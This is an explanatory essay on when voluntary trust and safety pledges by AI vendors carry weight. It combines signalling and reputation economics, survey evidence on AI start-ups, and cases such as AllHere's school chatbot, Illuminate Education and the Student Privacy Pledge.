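# When voluntary trust and safety pledges by AI vendors carry real weight

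## What a vendor's pledge is and what could make the vendor keep it

A voluntary trust and safety pledge is a public promise that a company makes about its own conduct without being legally required to. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) make many such promises, for example that their software treats people fairly or that customers' data stay private. The pledges of the large AI developers get most of the attention, but many schools, clinics and employers buy their AI from much smaller firms. A small AI vendor has few staff and little public profile, and usually builds its product on another company's model. A typical one might employ fifteen people, rent access to a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), and add the screens, instructions and links to customer records that a recruiter or a school needs.

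The promises come in several forms. The easiest to make is a page of principles on the vendor's own website, which the vendor can quickly write and delete. A vendor may also sign a pledge drafted by an industry group and so join a scheme of self-regulation, meaning rules that an industry writes and applies to its own members. Some self-regulatory bodies make referrals, meaning they hand a case to a public enforcer when a firm refuses to take part or comply. A badge, or seal, is an image that a vendor displays to show that it meets an outside body's rules, and a certificate is a longer document that serves the same purpose. The body that grants either one is a certifier, whose job is to check the holder. The promise may also be a single line in an advertisement, such as "bias-free screening". A careful advertiser has substantiation for such a line, meaning evidence it holds before making the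 claim.

### Who relies on the promise and who bears the harm

The organisation that relies on a pledge is often not the one that suffers when the vendor breaks it. For example, if an employer buys a screening tool and the vendor breaks its pledge, job applicants may be unfairly rejected. A 2024 school case is a more detailed example.

AllHere, founded in 2016, had for years mainly sold schools a text-messaging system for reducing absences when the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the United States, hired it for $6 million to build "Ed", a chatbot that would answer questions from pupils and parents. AllHere ran the chatbot on a Microsoft service that integrates with ChatGPT. As Keierleber reported in *Whistleblower* (2024), AllHere's former senior director of software engineering, Chris Whiteley, warned the district that Ed put pupils' personal information into every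 prompt, even when the question didn't call for it. Whiteley also said that Ed sent seven of every eight requests to servers abroad. When sent "Hello", the chatbot replied with a pupil's grades and progress toward graduation. These allegations come from one former employee, whom AllHere had laid off that April, though he supported them with source code.

The district was the customer, and its contract required AllHere to follow the district's information security policies. The families had not chosen the chatbot and could not control what it did with their children's records. The case was favourable to the buyer in two ways. A contract term gives a buyer more than a pledge does, because a court can enforce it. AllHere also had a higher profile than most small vendors, and *Time* magazine had just named it among the world's top education technology companies. If Whiteley is right, neither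 advantage ensured that the data was handled carefully, and a principles page from an unknown firm deserves even less confidence.

### Hidden quality and costly signals

A vendor knows how carefully it handles data, but a buyer cannot learn this from a demonstration. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows what this kind of hidden quality does to a market, with used cars as the example. Suppose the cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Each owner values a car at its quality and each buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. A lower price drives away the better of the remaining cars and lowers the average again, so no cars are sold at any price.

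Pledges can have a similar problem. A careful vendor pays for bias tests and privacy engineering, while a careless one can publish the same pledge without paying for either. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay only for average care, which may not cover the careful vendor's costs. Economists call this adverse selection. With badges, it means that less trustworthy firms tend to seek a badge more eagerly than trustworthy ones when it is easy to get. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested this on website seals. Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, and brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate by buying elsewhere, though an unknown vendor has little brand reputation to lose.

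A good seller can also do something visible that a bad seller would find too expensive. In an example from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973), employers cannot distinguish workers who produce 1 from workers who produce 2. Education doesn't raise anyone's output, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, a less productive worker would net only 0.5 by studying (2 minus 1.5), and so accepts the wage of 1. A more productive worker nets 1.25 by studying (2 minus 0.75) and does so, which lets employers use education to tell the two apart.

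The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences noted in *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), its account of the economics prize that Akerlof and Spence shared with Joseph Stiglitz, that the costs have to differ enough for the signal to work. If the employers in the example asked for only 0.8 units, the less productive workers would net 1.2 by studying, and everybody would study. A badge that is easy to earn fails in the same way. A principles page fails more completely, because it costs careless and careful vendors the same. An outside test of the product can work as a signal if a careless vendor would have to rebuild the product to pass. Spence had in mind markets with many sellers who appear too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, which fairly describes small AI vendors.

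### A test for a vendor moved only by money

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied promises that no court will enforce, made by firms whose managers put no value on honesty. Such a firm can still have a reason to keep its word, because breaking it would lose the firm profit on future sales. In their model, every customer hears of a broken promise by the next round of purchases, and nobody trusts the firm again. The firm therefore keeps its promise only if the present value of that lost profit is greater than the one-time gain from cheating.

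Even if every customer hears when a firm cheats, that isn't enough to keep it honest. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, the firm earns nothing extra by being honest, so it cheats. Customers have to pay somewhat more than cost to give it a reason not to. Competing firms then spend the surplus on things that become worthless if the firm loses its reputation, such as a logo or an expensive sign. Klein and Leffler liken this spending to collateral that the firm forfeits if it cheats.

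AI vendors call for two changes to the model. Customers may never learn of a breach, and a court or regulator may sometimes impose a penalty. With both changes, a vendor moved only by money keeps a costly promise when

c < p × (R + S)

Here c is what the vendor saves by breaking the promise, and p is the chance that someone discovers the breach and proves it. R is the profit on the vendor's reputational exposure, which is the future business it would lose if the breach became known. S is the penalty it would actually pay. In Klein and Leffler's own case, p is 1 and S is 0. A buyer drafting a contract can put rough figures on all four quantities. Even without figures, the inequality implies that a safeguard will make no difference to a vendor of this kind unless it lowers c or raises p, R or S.

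### Why the right-hand side tends to be small

Discovery is probably the weakest point. A school cannot tell from the screen which country's servers processed a question. Whiteley knew because of a senior engineering job at the company. According to Whiteley, none of the district, its inspector general or the state education department answered the warnings. The inspector general's investigators interviewed Whiteley on July 2, 2024, the day after the press published the allegations, as Keierleber reported in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* (2024). The district said that it had closely reviewed the platform for compliance with privacy law, according to EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024). If a buyer of that size can miss such a problem, a single clinic is unlikely to do better. The clinic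 cannot count on campaigners to look on its behalf either. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, observes that activists who lack good information may target a company because it is large and visible, even if its record is no worse than its competitors'.

If the breach comes out, word of it may not reach many other customers. Klein and Leffler point out that people who compare notes are more likely to have bought from the same firm when the firm is large. Two school principals who meet at a conference have probably both used Microsoft's products, but probably not those of the same fifteen-person company. Klein and Leffler's economic model also assumes that a disgraced firm can't return to the industry under a new name, which a small software company might do cheaply. And a vendor that rents its AI model and servers by the month has little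 sunk investment to lose along with its reputation.

R also depends on how long the vendor expects to last. A firm that is about to close has no future sales to lose, and a start-up running out of cash may be in that position without its customers knowing. On June 14, 2024, AllHere announced on its website that it had furloughed most of its staff of about 50. By then the company had little future business for a good reputation to protect, even though the chatbot had launched only that March.

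A fine or an award of damages counts toward S only up to the amount the vendor can pay. If a court orders a company with $200,000 in the bank to pay $10 million, S is at most $200,000. A company with too few assets to pay what a court could order is judgment-proof. AllHere filed for liquidation in August 2024 with liabilities of $1.75 million, as Russ reported in *Schools Chatbot Co. Seeks Liquidation Amid Data Concerns* (2024), so a family with a privacy claim would have had to compete with other creditors for whatever remained. Prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with fraud that November, but the accusation, as Neumeister described it in *Founder of artificial intelligence company used by schools in Los Angeles* (2024), concerned investors' money, not pupils' data.

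R can, however, be large compared with c for a vendor that earns most of its income from one hospital group or school district, because losing that customer would mean losing most of its future income. That helps only if the customer can find out that the pledge was broken and the vendor expects to survive. AllHere's Los Angeles contract was worth half of the $12 million in venture capital it had ever raised, which presumably gave it a strong reason to keep the district content. R is also higher for a vendor that expects to grow quickly, because it has more future sales at stake than its present size suggests.

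Buyers in a close-knit trade may raise both p and R by talking to one another, though they can pass on praise as easily as warnings. After the AllHere affair, Rachel White, who studies school superintendents at the University of Texas at Austin, advised district leaders to do their own checks before accepting a trusted colleague's recommendation (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure*, 2026).

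### What the test leaves out

Some founders keep promises because they believe in them. Lenox accepts that the owners of a closely held private company may give up profit for the public good, but expects this to be rare, because shareholders tend to remove managers who do so and competitors tend to undercut them. This exception matters more for small vendors than for the chemical companies Lenox studied, because a founder who owns the whole firm has no other shareholders to answer to, though one who has taken venture capital has less freedom. Even so, a buyer will find it hard to tell from a well-written pledge whether the founder believes in it.

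Staff who care also change the calculation. They may refuse to cut corners and may report others who do, which raises p from the inside. Whiteley did this, at first without result.

Some promises cost nothing to keep. A vendor with no use for recordings of customers' calls gives up nothing by promising to delete them. When c is zero, even a faint chance of losing one customer is enough to give the vendor a reason to keep the promise, so the buyer can believe it. But a record of keeping that promise is no evidence of how the vendor will treat one that costs money.

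The inequality also assumes that the vendor can do what it promised. Whiteley judged that AllHere's senior executives "didn't understand how to protect data". A penalty may motivate such a company without making it more competent, so a buyer has to ask about skill as well as motive.

### Selection and effect

Comparing the behavior of companies that sign pledges with that of companies that don't doesn't replace theory, because it can't show by itself whether signing made the difference. Suppose 100 vendors of hiring tools sign a fairness pledge and 100 do not, and auditors later find serious bias in 10 of the signers' tools and 20 of the others'. Perhaps more careful firms signed, and they would have done just as well without the pledge, or perhaps signing changed what the firms did. The figures fit either explanation, or any mixture of the two.

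The comparison can also hide a pledge's effect. If the vendors with the worst records sign to repair their image, and the pledge then improves their conduct, they may still end up looking no better than non-signers. To separate the pledge's effect from differences in who signs, a researcher needs to know how the firms behaved before signing and how their conduct then changed compared with that of similar firms that didn't sign. Even then, the two groups may differ in some way that nobody measured.

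Lenox summarises research of this kind on Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association began in 1989. Dirtier firms were generally more likely to join, a case of adverse selection. After joining, members cut their toxic emissions no faster than non-members, and there was weak evidence that they cut them more slowly. During its first decade, the programme let members monitor themselves and expelled nobody for non-compliance. These findings are therefore a reason to doubt unpoliced pledges, but a strictly policed one might do better.

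A regulator considering a pledge scheme instead of a rule needs to know whether the scheme changes how vendors behave. For a buyer who only wants to pick a decent vendor, it is enough that careful firms are the ones that sign. But once buyers start to favour signers, careless vendors have a reason to sign too, and they will stay out only if signing is harder for them than for careful ones.

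## How AI companies and AI start-ups have kept their pledges so far

A buyer who knows nothing else about a vendor can start with how well similar companies have kept their AI pledges. The record is most detailed for large companies. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on what they could and couldn't do. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these commitments.

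### The large companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on them. A company earned a point for each item that its own published documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on securing their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy of it. They averaged 17% there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

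These scores measure public disclosure, so a company that publishes nothing fails. A zero for model weights means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate published evidence that the company protects them. A company may guard its weights well but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. Some signers also develop few models of their own, so the promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them.

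The scoring could be generous too. Fourteen companies got full marks for the commitment on labelling AI-made sound and images, many of them because they had no product that made either. Wang and colleagues also left out press reports and leaks, so a company that described a practice and then neglected it would keep its point. The true share of promises kept could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

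Scores on individual items varied widely. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which is also useful advertising. Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real influence, for example by including the teams' checks in the pre-launch process. A company motivated only by profit would behave in much the same way, keeping the promises that cost it little.

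The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better fit what the early signers already did. But six of the seven early signers are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments. The seventh, Inflection, was a much smaller company and scored 37%, below the average for the late signers. This is only one company, but its score suggests that size or the association's help may matter more than signing early. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the figures don't show whether the pledges changed what companies did or whether the early signers were already doing more of what the pledges asked for.

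A company can also avoid breaking a pledge by weakening or dropping it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all done this with pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Seven outside experts graded nine large AI developers for the index, and Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+.

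The institute is a non-profit that has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The French developer Mistral, which got an F, objected that the grading penalises companies that release their models for others to modify. Both points are reasons for caution about the grades, but they matter less for the finding on pause pledges, because anyone can compare the pledges' old wording with the new.

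Researchers, journalists and governments read what large AI companies publish and notice when it changes. But if a fifteen-person company deletes a sentence from its principles page, probably nobody will have kept the old version. A buyer who plans to rely on such a page should save a dated copy.

### How many small firms make a promise

Researchers have mostly had to study small firms by asking their founders or reading their websites. For *Ethical AI Development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed founders and executives of AI start-ups around the world between January and March 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They received 225 replies, a response rate of 6%, and analysed 160 firms. These firms had 36 employees on average, and about a third had fewer than 11. Of the firms analysed, 93 (58%) said they had a set of ethical AI principles.

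That 58% share is probably too high for start-ups in general, since a founder who has thought about ethics is more likely to answer a survey about it. If founders with principles were twice as likely to reply as founders without them, a true share of 41% would produce 58% among the replies. Bessen and colleagues corrected their later analysis for who replied, but they based the correction on each firm's age and location, so it could not remove this kind of difference.

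*Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (Ahmed and Jia, 2024) covers 8,734 firms that either held an AI patent or had advertised at least five AI jobs in 2019. Six research assistants searched the web for the firms' official AI principles and found them in English for 125 firms, or 1.4%. Of those 125, 86 were listed on a stock exchange, although private firms and start-ups made up the vast majority of the 8,734.

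In 2025, Ryan Sloan, a data scientist writing for the news site GeekWire, ran a program that read the home pages of 187 fast-growing start-ups in the Pacific Northwest and every page linked from them. Only 19% of the companies that talked about AI wrote anything about using it responsibly, even though a single sentence in favour of responsible AI would have counted. The program would have missed a policy buried deeper in a site.

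The three figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things. A founder answering a survey can count an internal document, or even an understanding among the staff, as a set of principles. But a buyer cannot hold a vendor to a document the vendor has never shared outside the company. Few small vendors publish principles, so a buyer can infer little from a missing principles page.

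Ahmed and Jia compared the listed companies' principles and found them very alike, with privacy, transparency, fairness and bias as the main themes, so having a page of principles does little to set a vendor apart from others that have one. A few companies go further. Sloan points to Textio, a Seattle software company whose page described some of the statistical methods it used to evaluate its models and reduce bias. A buyer can ask to see the results of such tests, which makes this kind of page more useful than a general statement of support for fairness.

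### How many have paid to keep one

Bessen and colleagues asked the firms with principles whether those principles had ever led them to turn down business, stop using some of their training data or dismiss an employee. Of all 160 firms, 23% had turned down business, 21% had dropped data and 7% had dismissed someone. That works out to about 40%, 35% and 11% of the 93 firms with principles.

More than half of the firms with principles reported giving something up for them in at least one of these ways. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) reports that the survey later grew to 376 replies and that the share of firms with principles barely changed, at 59%. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising a paper on the larger survey, says 40% had never given anything up to follow their policy, apparently counting only firms that had one. On these figures, about 59 of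 every 100 start-ups that replied had principles, and about 35 had given something up for them.

The other 24 had not necessarily broken their word. Bessen, Impink and colleagues point out in *Ethics and AI Startups* that some firms may never have faced a situation that called for their principles. A start-up that sells scheduling software to dentists, for example, may go years without an offer it should refuse. A firm that turned down one customer on principle may also have accepted another against its principles. Nobody asked the founders how often they had set their principles aside, so it is impossible to calculate how often start-ups keep their promises.

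Founders also reported their own firms' sacrifices, and nobody checked their answers. Bessen and colleagues accept that some of these events might have happened anyway. For example, a founder may remember firing a careless programmer on ethical grounds when the firm would have fired that person for poor work.

Some evidence links principles to better data practices. Firms with principles were more likely to report encrypting their data, logging who opened it and removing details that identify people. Passwords and legal contracts, which cost little, were about equally common in firms with and without principles. These practices are also self-reported, but a buyer can check the access log by asking for a demonstration.

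Dropping training data, one of the three sacrifices, has become less relevant since 2021 because a vendor that rents its model from another company may have no training data to drop. The nearest equivalent today might be paying more for servers in the customer's country, or giving up the use of customers' records to improve the product. Nobody appears to have surveyed small vendors about such sacrifices.

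### Pressure from partners, the law and recruits

The start-ups that took costly steps tended to have someone outside the firm to answer to. Start-ups that obtained data by collaborating with a technology firm were 23 percentage points more likely than others to have turned down business because of their principles, 15 points more likely to have dropped data and 10 points more likely to have dismissed someone. Start-ups with experience complying with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, were 18 points more likely to have dropped data, but GDPR experience made no clear difference to whether they had turned down business or dismissed staff. Firms with fewer than 11 employees were not clearly less likely than larger ones to have taken any of the three steps.

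Bessen and colleagues offer two explanations for the link with technology firms. A company that shares its data may insist that its partners adopt principles to limit its own liability, or it may teach them its own habits. Either would encourage a buyer, because even a start-up unknown to the public would have a partner whose good opinion it needs. A buyer can apply similar pressure through its contract.

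But these figures are weaker evidence of outside pressure than they look. Start-ups with a data partner were also 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, and a firm without principles could not report acting on them. If the additional adopters acted on their principles as often as other firms with principles, adoption alone would account for about 9 points of the 23-point gap in turning down business. The partners may also have chosen start-ups that were already careful.

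Many of the partners were probably not tech giants either. The survey question referred only to "other technology firms". In the larger survey, 48% of start-ups had a data-sharing relationship, but only 15% had one with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

The GDPR result may be partly circular. Bessen and colleagues counted a firm as having GDPR experience if it had created a compliance position, moved resources to compliance or deleted data to comply. A founder who deleted personal records because of the law might also report having dropped them on principle, so the same deletion would count as both cause and effect. Still, the legal duty made some firms go through their data, which a voluntary principle may never do.

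The survey's finding about data partners may not apply to small vendors that only rent a model from a large technology company. Renting a model doesn't make them data partners in the survey's sense, and accepting a supplier's standard terms online involves much less scrutiny than negotiating access to another company's data.

Recruiting is another source of pressure. Ahmed and Jia argue that AI scientists tend to care about responsible AI and are scarce enough to be choosy about employers, so firms publish principles to attract them. They measured demand for these scientists by counting advertisements for AI jobs that required a PhD. Each one-unit rise on their logarithmic scale was associated with 22% higher odds of having published principles, which would raise a firm's chance from 10% to about 12%. A firm's AI research papers also predicted whether it had principles, but its AI patents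 did not. This supports the idea that the pressure comes from research scientists more than from AI work in general.

Still, Ahmed and Jia measured whether firms published principles, not whether they kept them. Employees who care about such principles don't always get their way once hired. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported in 2023 that ethics staff at technology companies often had little support from senior leaders and had to rely on persuading engineers and product managers. A vendor that rents its model needs few research scientists, so this pressure hardly affects it.

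Investors seem to give little weight to a written policy. Impink found no link between having a policy and raising more money later, but did find a link between funding and actions such as dropping data or turning down business. According to Gilbert + Tobin's summary, the link was strong only for start-ups that had taken three or more such actions. The summary's explanation is that a policy is easy to copy and ignore, which makes it a poor signal in Spence's sense. The causation may run the other way, since a start-up that investors already favour can more easily turn customers away.

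### A starting point for an unknown vendor

The evidence on small vendors is thin. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of how people in industry practice responsible AI. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two included a controlled experiment. Interviews can show why a pledge is hard to keep, for example because staff lack training or support, but not how often companies keep their pledges.

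Some kinds of vendor are especially hard to judge. Fewer than 20% of the start-ups with principles in the 2021 survey sold to education, so schools can learn little from it. Small companies that build on ready-made AI have also been studied less than the developers of well-known products. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined how AI vendors invite outsiders to report security flaws, using a sample that included the largest companies. A preliminary look at smaller vendors suggested that they were not yet inviting reports about AI flaws in particular.

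None of these studies tracked whether a group of small vendors kept their pledges, so buyers have no base rate for how often such vendors do. The nearest substitutes are the 53% of items that large, closely watched companies could document and the roughly 60% of start-ups with principles that recalled making a sacrifice for them at least once. Keeping a promise every time is harder than making one sacrifice for it, and the start-ups that answered the survey were probably better than average. A reasonable starting assumption is that an unknown vendor has no better than an even chance of keeping a promise that requires sacrifice. This estimate rests on judgement rather than measurement, so good evidence about the particular vendor should quickly outweigh it.

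A good way to get such evidence is to ask the vendor the survey's own question about when it last lost a sale or a useful dataset because of its principles. Unlike the researchers, a buyer can also ask to see the emails. A young company may honestly have no example, but a detailed account of a refused contract, with proof, is better evidence than the vendor's principles page.

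## Test whether the wording can be broken

A buyer should check that a promise can be broken before asking whether the vendor keeps it. For example, almost any conduct is consistent with "we take privacy seriously". If nothing the vendor does would count as a breach, nobody can prove one, so p in the inequality is zero and the size of the penalty makes no difference.

### Seven parts of a breakable promise

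The table lists seven things to look for. The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, forms a complete promise about an imaginary hiring tool. Its figures are only examples.

| Part | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The company's legal name, and whether the promise covers its suppliers | Acme Hiring Ltd |
| Action | Something an observer could see the company do or fail to do | will compare how often its tool recommends men and women for interview, |
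| Standard | A number, a named technical standard or a flat ban | and will withdraw any version that recommends one group less than 80% as often as the other. |
| Deadline | A date or a time limit | It will run the comparison every March |
| Products | Which products, versions and users the promise covers | on every version it sells. |
| Evidence | What the company will publish, and when | It will publish the figures by 30 April, whether or not the tool passes. |
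| Change | How the company may alter or withdraw the promise | It will give customers 90 days' notice before changing or ending this promise. |

The publication date matters because outsiders can't watch Acme run its comparison, but they can see on 1 May whether the figures have appeared. Without a notice period, a company can escape a precise promise by rewriting it, as several large AI developers did with their pledges to pause.

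### Three promises from education companies

Illuminate Education sells software that schools use to track grades, attendance and behaviour. From 2017 to 2022 its privacy policy said "We protect your data like it's our own", according to the *Complaint* against it by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection regulator in the United States. The sentence names no action, standard or deadline, so a company that was careless with its own data could truthfully say it. Illuminate's contracts were much more specific. It promised school districts in Colorado that it would encrypt pupils' data to a named federal standard, and it promised some districts in New York and Connecticut notice of a breach within as little as 24 or 48 hours.

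GoGuardian sells software for monitoring students. When an industry promise called the Student Privacy Pledge ended in 2025, the company said it would "continue to uphold all requirements" but remove references to the Pledge from its website (Mollenkamp, *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away*, 2025). The statement gives no end date and no way to check whether the company complies. It also relies on a text that new customers would no longer find on GoGuardian's site.

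Proctortrack, whose software supervises online exams, has posted a much fuller promise, but the definitions on its *Privacy Pledge* page narrow it considerably. These definitions come from the original version of the same industry pledge. They limit "student" to pupils at American elementary and secondary schools, so the promise doesn't cover university students taking exams.

Illuminate was far bigger than a typical small AI vendor, but a start-up could copy its sentence about protecting data in a minute. A version that an outsider could check might read:

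> From 1 March 2027, we will encrypt every pupil record we store or send, including backups, in all products we sell to schools. We will close a departing employee's accounts within one day. We will tell each affected district about a breach within 48 hours of discovering it. Every year an outside security firm will test whether we do these things, and we will publish its result on each point by 30 June. We will give districts 90 days' notice of any change, and no change will apply to records we already hold.

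If the FTC's allegations are right, Illuminate broke this promise several times. It stored pupils' data unencrypted until at least January 2022. A hacker got in that winter with the access key of an employee who had left in April 2018. Illuminate then told some districts about the breach almost two years late.

The annual test might have exposed the problem sooner. Illuminate was already paying an outside firm for security assessments, and in January 2020 the firm gave it a C and warned of weak access controls. The FTC says schools and parents had no way of knowing about these weaknesses. If Illuminate had promised to publish the result, its customers could have asked about the C nearly two years before the theft.

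### Why honest vendors also prefer vague wording

A precise promise exposes an honest vendor to blame for ordinary mistakes. A vendor that promises notice within 48 hours and takes 60 has broken its promise, while a competitor that promised "prompt" notice and took a week can argue that it kept its promise. The FTC based a separate charge of deception on Illuminate's promises about notice, and a lawyer advising another vendor might well conclude that the vendor should put fewer numbers in its written promises.

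Vague wording is not a complete defence, since the FTC also cited the sentences in Illuminate's privacy policy as implying that its security was reasonable. But whether security was "reasonable" is easier to dispute than whether a company missed a deadline.

The risk of blame also makes a precise promise informative. Suppose a missed deadline costs a vendor $40,000 in refunds and lost business. A careful vendor misses the deadline in 5% of years and a careless one in 50%, so the promise costs them an average of $2,000 and $20,000 a year, respectively. If the promise brings in $10,000 a year of extra profit, only the careful vendor gains by making it, and it works as a signal in Spence's sense. But if only one missed deadline in ten is discovered, the careless vendor's average cost falls to $2,000, and it will make the promise too.

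A buyer who wants a precise pledge should allow for honest failure. A customer-service vendor might promise to answer nine complaints in ten within two days and to report the ones it answers late. The buyer should also be more lenient about failures the vendor reports than about those somebody else discovers. Otherwise the vendor has good reason to go back to promising only "prompt" answers.

### The terms of the Student Privacy Pledge

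The Student Privacy Pledge is the closest precedent for small AI vendors that sell to institutions. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit, and the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, created it in 2014 for companies that handled pupils' data for American schools. More than 300 companies had signed by 2016, and nearly 500 by the time it ended, according to FPF's *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025).

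The original pledge had twelve commitments. A revised version, which took effect in December 2020, had fourteen, of which six covered things signatories would not do and eight covered things they would. Signatories promised not to sell pupils' personal information, use it to target advertisements at pupils based on their behaviour, or build profiles of pupils for purposes that neither the school nor the family had authorised. They also promised to disclose what they collected, hold their suppliers to the same commitments and run a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect the data.

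Some of these commitments were easier to break than others. The ban on selling data had no exceptions, so a single sale would breach it. The security commitment set no technical standard. Signatories also promised not to "knowingly" keep personal information for longer than they needed it for authorised purposes, but a company that has lost track of its files can say that it did not knowingly keep them. The FTC alleges that Illuminate had no full inventory of its data and still held a former New York customer's records from about 2011 to 2013.

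The revised text also left room for a dispute about AI, because it did not mention training AI models. It allowed companies to use pupils' data for authorised school purposes, and its examples of such purposes included developing and improving educational products. A vendor could argue that this covered training an AI tutor on pupils' essays, but a school could reply that the definition of school purposes was limited to work that schools customarily direct.

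### What FPF checked before a company signed

Before a company could sign the Student Privacy Pledge, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) read its privacy policy and terms of service and asked for changes where they conflicted with the Pledge. In 2020, FPF's *How the Student Privacy Pledge Bolsters Legal Requirements and Supports Better Privacy* reported 436 signatories and well over 1,000 applications since June 2016. Most applications had therefore not added a company to the list, but the gap is not a rejection rate, because some may have been repeat attempts or abandoned forms.

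According to FPF, nearly every applicant changed its policies or practices to sign, and some consulted lawyers and compliance staff for the first time. That is an achievement for a free scheme, especially among start-ups that may have copied their first privacy policy from another company.

A reviewer can't tell from a privacy policy whether a server encrypts its files. The 2020 text stated that the Pledge was not a third-party audit. The review could show that a company's documents contradicted the Pledge, but not whether the company followed those documents.

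### The dispute over definitions

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, examined the Pledge in 2016 and generally liked its twelve commitments, but objected to the definitions they relied on. Information counted as a student's personal information only if the company collected and maintained it on an individual level and also linked it to "personally identifiable information", which the Pledge did not define. EFF thought a company could therefore collect a student's search history as long as it did not attach the student's name. The Pledge also covered only services "designed and marketed" for schools, which left out general-purpose websites and the makers of laptops and tablets.

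The 2020 revision broadened the definition of personal information by borrowing one from a Californian law. Rob Ferrari pointed out in EFF's 2021 critique of the revision that the Californian definition used the undefined term "personally identifiable information". The Pledge also exempted "de-identified" data without saying what a company had to do to de-identify it. A vendor might replace each pupil's name with an ID number, keep everything else in the file and claim the exemption.

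Ferrari also found the new commitments too weak to break. Signatories had to provide "resources" to help schools protect privacy, but a short manual might have been enough. They also had to "incorporate privacy and security" when developing products, and a company might claim that publishing a privacy policy met this requirement.

Many commitments also did not apply if the school, a parent or a pupil consented. Ferrari doubted that such consent would always be meaningful, because some schools lack the training to judge a request and a family can hardly refuse software that a whole class uses.

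FPF defended the limit on products, saying that a company should not have to redesign a service for the general public just because it had also signed a promise about schools, and that most state student privacy laws drew the same line. That is a fair reason, but FPF also said that one of the most common misunderstandings about the Pledge was that it covered everything a signatory sold. When many readers misunderstand a promise in the same way, a buyer should ask the vendor to name the products it covers.

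### Whether anyone could enforce it

FPF's main answer to its critics was that the Pledge was legally enforceable, because the FTC and state attorneys general can treat a broken public promise as deception. It argued that they would find it much harder to bring such a case without the Pledge. Ferrari replied that they seldom tried to bring one. Of 66 consumer privacy cases the FTC had reviewed since the start of 2018, none was mainly about students. EFF had complained to the FTC that Google was violating the Pledge, and by the autumn of 2016 the FTC had not acted.

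One state did sue over an alleged breach. The New Mexico Attorney General's *Complaint* (2020) accused Google of recording pupils' web searches and YouTube viewing, in breach of the Pledge it had signed in January 2015. Google denied the allegations. That September a federal judge dismissed the claim under federal children's privacy law and declined to take up the state-law claims, including deception, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Order on Google's Motion to Dismiss and Motion for Judicial Notice* (2020). The court therefore never decided whether Google had broken the Pledge or what would follow if it had.

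Google's December 2021 settlement included $3.8 million for a project on children's education and online safety but no finding that the company had broken the federal law, according to Axios' *Google settles children's privacy suits brought by New Mexico* (2021).

In a 2021 reply to Ferrari, Cope and colleagues, Amelia Vance of FPF said that attorneys general had used the Pledge to take action against vendors. A year later, a trade magazine wrote that nobody had tested whether the Pledge was enforceable. Both statements fit the Google case, in which an attorney general relied on the Pledge but no judge ruled on it.

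### The removal of Illuminate and PowerSchool

When FPF heard a complaint about a signatory, it usually tried to bring the company back into compliance, reasoning that a company it removed would no longer be bound by the pledge. This makes sense for a company willing to improve, but it also meant that a signatory could expect to stay on the list after a first complaint.

In August 2022, Illuminate Education became the first company FPF removed from the Student Privacy Pledge. THE Journal's *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022) reported the removal and called enforcement untested. The previous winter, a hacker had spent almost two weeks in Illuminate's systems and taken data on 10.1 million students, according to a later FTC figure. Illuminate noticed only when several of its websites stopped working.

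After widespread press reports, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) opened a review and asked Illuminate whether it had encrypted all its student data. Illuminate would not confirm that it had. *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge* lists two Pledge commitments that a failure to encrypt would violate: to maintain a reasonably designed security programme, and to comply with applicable laws, including a New York law that explicitly required encryption. The security commitment was general enough to leave room for argument, but the New York law set the precise standard that the Pledge lacked.

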